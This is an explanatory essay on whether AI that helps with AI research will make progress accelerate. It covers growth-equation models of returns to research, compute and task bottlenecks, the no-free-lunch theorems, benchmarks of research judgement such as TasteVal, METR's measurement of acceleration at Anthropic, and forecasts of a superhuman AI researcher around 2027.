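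The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that a fixed test also limits improvement, which slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. If two agents both solve all 100 tasks, the loop can't use their scores to choose between them. The Cambridge team and its collaborators propose a method for overcoming this limit. But if the test gets harder as the agent improves, scores from different rounds are no longer comparable. As a compromise, Tan and colleagues suggest letting the tests that guide the search expand between rounds while keeping a separate hidden test the same.

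Reinforcement learning has the advantage that games and simulators score agents automatically. But each measurement of an improver requires an entire search. With three searches on each side, as in the robot study, the comparison of outer loops suggested earlier for Disco57 would take about 393,000 core-hours. Even if every search on one side beat every search on the other, the result would only just reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

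## Models of whether better research tools speed up further progress

Each round of MetaRSI added less than the one before, even after its improver got better. Ordinary research has the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out even as tools improve. Economists have modelled this for decades, and forecasters now use their models to ask whether AI that helps with AI research will make progress accelerate.

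### From Good's argument to a growth equation

I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

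Whether machines that design better machines can improve without limit depends on the size of each successive gain. Suppose the first machine designs a second that is 10 points better, the second designs a third that is 5 points better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. If the gains are instead 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He proposed that each side of the debate write down its expected returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could count against it.

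Many forecasters start from a curve that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. By one measure, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. The equation is

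growth rate of A = constant × L^λ / A^β

where L is the research input. The exponent λ sets how much extra research helps, and is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

If AI does the research, L can grow along with A. Suppose they grow in proportion, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4. When A doubles, the doubled research input multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52, while the harder problems divide it by 2^0.4, or 1.32. The growth rate therefore rises by 15%, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the two exponents are swapped, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

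| Doubling | Years it takes if λ − β = 0.2 | Total years | Years it takes if λ − β = −0.2 | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 0.57 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 10th | 0.29 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 20 |
| 20th | 0.07 | 7.2 | 14 | 101 |

Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years, which is impossible. The 51st doubling would take less than nine hours, while training a frontier model can take three months. Some components also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no rewrite can make it more than twice as fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore includes in its model the distance to the limits of software, which determines how far a burst of acceleration goes.

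The slowing case still produces a thousandfold improvement in 20 years, so better research tools can be useful even when growth slows.

The result also depends on L growing in proportion to A. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises research input by 0.5%, growth accelerates only when λ/2 is larger than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, growth slows down.

### How large are the returns?

Forecasters usually combine the two exponents into the *returns to research*, r = λ/β. If L grows as fast as A, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. Forecasters can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. When A grows at a steady rate, the growth in research exactly offsets the increasing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

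In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from such evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, and Parker Whitfill later estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

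The time this takes depends on the values of λ and β as well as on r. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and a tenfold increase in pace takes about seven times as long as the first doubling. Halving both, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, leaves r at 1.5, but the same increase then takes about 13 times as long as the first doubling.

The estimates of r are also sensitive to the data. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research input both triple every year, which gives r = 1, the borderline. They also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all parts of training are counted, which would raise r to 2.1. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, and r is lower if total research input is growing faster than threefold a year.

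Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much AI currently contributes to research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r = 1, research input must double over those 4.5 points to keep growth from slowing, which requires about 15% more research productivity per point. Their rough estimate of the gain is 9% per point, which multiplies research input by only about 1.5 over the same 4.5 points. By this calculation, the feedback existed in September 2026 but was too weak to sustain acceleration. They add that it has been getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon.

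The 9% figure relies on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the answer. But unlike Good's argument, the calculation shows what someone would have to measure.

### The slowest part of the cycle

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, with 60 spent training agents and 40 spent designing the search, writing code and interpreting results. If a better update rule makes training three times faster, training takes 20 hours and the cycle takes 60, so the whole cycle is only 1.67 times faster.

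Making training three times faster again shortens the cycle to about 47 hours, a further speedup of 1.29 times. A third such improvement speeds up the cycle by only 1.11 times. Each improvement triples the speed of training, but each helps less than the one before because training takes up a smaller share of the cycle. Even if training were instant, 40 hours of other work would remain.

AI can also take over some of that other work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: AI labour gets cheaper, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In the example, cheaper AI labour can't shorten the cycle below 40 hours, but an AI that instantly does half of the remaining work can cut it to 20. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth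 despite such bottlenecks. They also note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Anthropic reports that lines of code merged per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, which is some evidence against the strictest version of the argument. If engineers spent half their time on other work that had to keep pace with the code, even instant coding could only double their output. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, applies a limit of this kind to Anthropic's figure. For output to rise eightfold, the other work must have sped up too, or not had to keep pace. But the extra code may also be worth less, because a team that tests eight times as many ideas won't make eight times as much progress if it tried the most promising ones first.

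### Can ideas replace computing power?

Many AI experiments are training runs, so thousands of automated researchers might still have to wait for chips. This constraint applies strongly to DiscoRL, whose first search took about 65,000 core-hours. Davidson and Houlden's model holds the compute for experiments constant, which makes sense for a rapid intelligence explosion because data centres take years to build.

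Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether compute and researchers are *substitutes*, so that more of one can make up for less of the other, or *complements*, so that the scarcer one limits progress. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and researchers are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a version that accounts for the size of state-of-the-art models.

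It isn't obvious which version is right. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as many chips, but the largest models also come to need ten times as much computation to train. The laboratory can now run ten times as many small experiments but no more full-size ones. This helps a lot if small experiments show what works in large models, and very little otherwise. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that automated research might improve these methods. Better algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. An update rule that needs half as much experience doubles the number of agents they can train.

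In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of language-model training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Over five years, that amounts to 98-fold and 8-fold. Some gains that look like better software therefore require more compute as well. A forecast that extrapolates the 98-fold gain while holding compute fixed may be too optimistic.

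Companies can use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, so compute won't stay fixed forever. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their wider model but expect it to be slower than the software loop.

### No free lunch

One mathematical objection to the idea that a learning algorithm can keep getting better comes from the *no free lunch* theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that all search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well on average over every possible problem. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse on others. Similar results hold for learning from examples.

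The reason is that "every possible problem" includes a huge number with no pattern. Suppose a slot machine has paid out nine times in a row. Among all possible sequences of ten results, exactly two begin with nine wins, one ending in a tenth win and the other in a loss. If every sequence is equally likely, the first nine wins don't help predict the tenth result. A player who stays at the machine does no better on average than one who leaves, so no update rule can help.

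Real tasks, by contrast, have regularities that an update rule can exploit. A slot machine that has paid out nine times is usually a good one, nearby states tend to have similar values, and the rules of a game rarely change between moves. The theorems are consistent with one rule being better than another on every task that people care about. Disco57's success on the held-out ProcGen games suggests that those games share useful structure with the Atari games.

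The part of the objection that remains is that discovered algorithms may not transfer to new tasks, as when Lange and colleagues' strategies failed on robots. Gains are also limited by how much structure tasks share. Once an update rule makes good use of that structure, further gains have to come from specialising, which helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Nobody knows how close current rules are to this point.

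### AI as a judge of experiments

If compute limits research, choosing experiments well is especially valuable. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. In the published sample task, which the benchmark doesn't use, the goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool ten times as large, in nine languages. The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 graphics card.

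Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

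The quality of the final results, measured against the expert's score at the end of the 40 hours, has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023 and hasn't sped up in the same way. Models are therefore getting much quicker at reaching a given result, while their progress beyond it is steadier. The speed trend matters more for the growth equation at the moment, because doubling the multiplier has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. But if the best approaches are out of reach, finding the second-best ones sooner will help less and less.

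The models also didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 submissions, and most of those with high multipliers combined known methods. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts' submissions didn't either. Doing well on these tasks may only require combining known methods skilfully. If so, the tasks can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing.

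Real research also rarely comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also doesn't test whether models can tell which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other people and 50% for guessing.

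Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that the outcome depends on how much of the research AI does. Each ECI point now adds about 15% to the effective compute for experiments. If AI directed all research, progress would keep accelerating on its own as long as each point also made AI researchers at least 21% more productive. Existing estimates of that productivity gain range from 15% to 30%. If a third of the budget still went to human researchers, the gain would have to be in the upper half of that range, and even that wouldn't be enough if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

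### What the laboratories report

Chan and colleagues collect several statements from AI companies that AI already does much of their research work. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI in practically all parts of the company. Google reports using it, to varying degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas.

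These figures describe how much AI takes part, which can rise a long way without progress getting faster. METR tried to measure the speed itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main results:

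- Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.
- On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the increase is 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- With models from all developers included, the increase is 1.4 times.
- AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

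Outsiders can't check the last estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the overall rate of AI progress would require speeding up researchers by much more than two times. AI ability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributes one unit a year and compute keeps its pace, doubling the total from two units to four requires three units from algorithms. If ideas and experiments matter equally for finding algorithms, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra estimates the required speed-up at very roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff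 informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Even a constant doubled pace would therefore require better and better tools, because the easy ideas would run out twice as fast. For progress to compound, the pace would have to keep rising as the tools improve. METR's comparison of two consecutive periods can't establish this because it shows only one increase in the rate of progress, and the rate might rise again or settle at the new level.

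### Forecasts for 2027

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to change its view of how much AI is speeding up progress. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the group's forecasts. Even with its most aggressive settings, the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. That November, the group concluded from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by that much.

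In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give somewhat different dates.

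| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Includes further speed-up from automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated work | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 | No |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

Three of these four methods give a date of 2027 or 2028 just by extending recent trends, without any compounding. Someone who doubts that improver gains will persist could therefore still accept an early date, but the group's expectations for what happens afterwards depend much more on feedback.

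The methods aren't independent, since several use the same company's data. METR's report influenced the group more than anything else did. If the true acceleration is closer to the 1.4 that METR found across all developers, the case for February 2027 is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

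### Where discovered update rules fit

Very little of this evidence concerns discovered reinforcement learning rules. TasteVal's tasks are secret, but the areas it names mostly involve preparing data for language models and training them. METR's main measurement covers whole models and doesn't separate the effect of the learning algorithm from the effects of data, compute or engineering. The companies' figures cover code and research work in general. Cunningham and colleagues note that even the basic data on how reinforcement learning improves with scale is largely unpublished.

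TasteVal found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, whereas the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results vary between identical runs and ignored any later improvement smaller than that. This weakness would matter in reinforcement learning research, where runs of the same program can give very different scores, as in RLDiscover.

Nobody has estimated λ or β for the discovery of update rules. Estimating them would require a series of searches with known inputs and results on a common scale. Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL provide only two data points, and their searches differed in much more than computing power.

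In systems like DiscoRL, the agents that a discovered rule trains don't help with the next search, so L doesn't grow with A. If people also keep the amount of research constant, the growth equation predicts that growth slows for any β above zero. With β = 0.4, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before. Adding chips and researchers can prevent the slowdown, but progress then depends on those additions.

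A discovered rule could contribute to the feedback loop if developers used it to train the language models that do research. Its effect would depend on how much of the training it improves. For example, if reinforcement learning accounts for 30% of the cost of training a model, a rule that cuts this part by 90% would reduce the total by 27%, and even eliminating this part would save only 30%. A rule that made the finished model a better researcher could have a much larger effect, but DiscoRL's results on games don't measure that.
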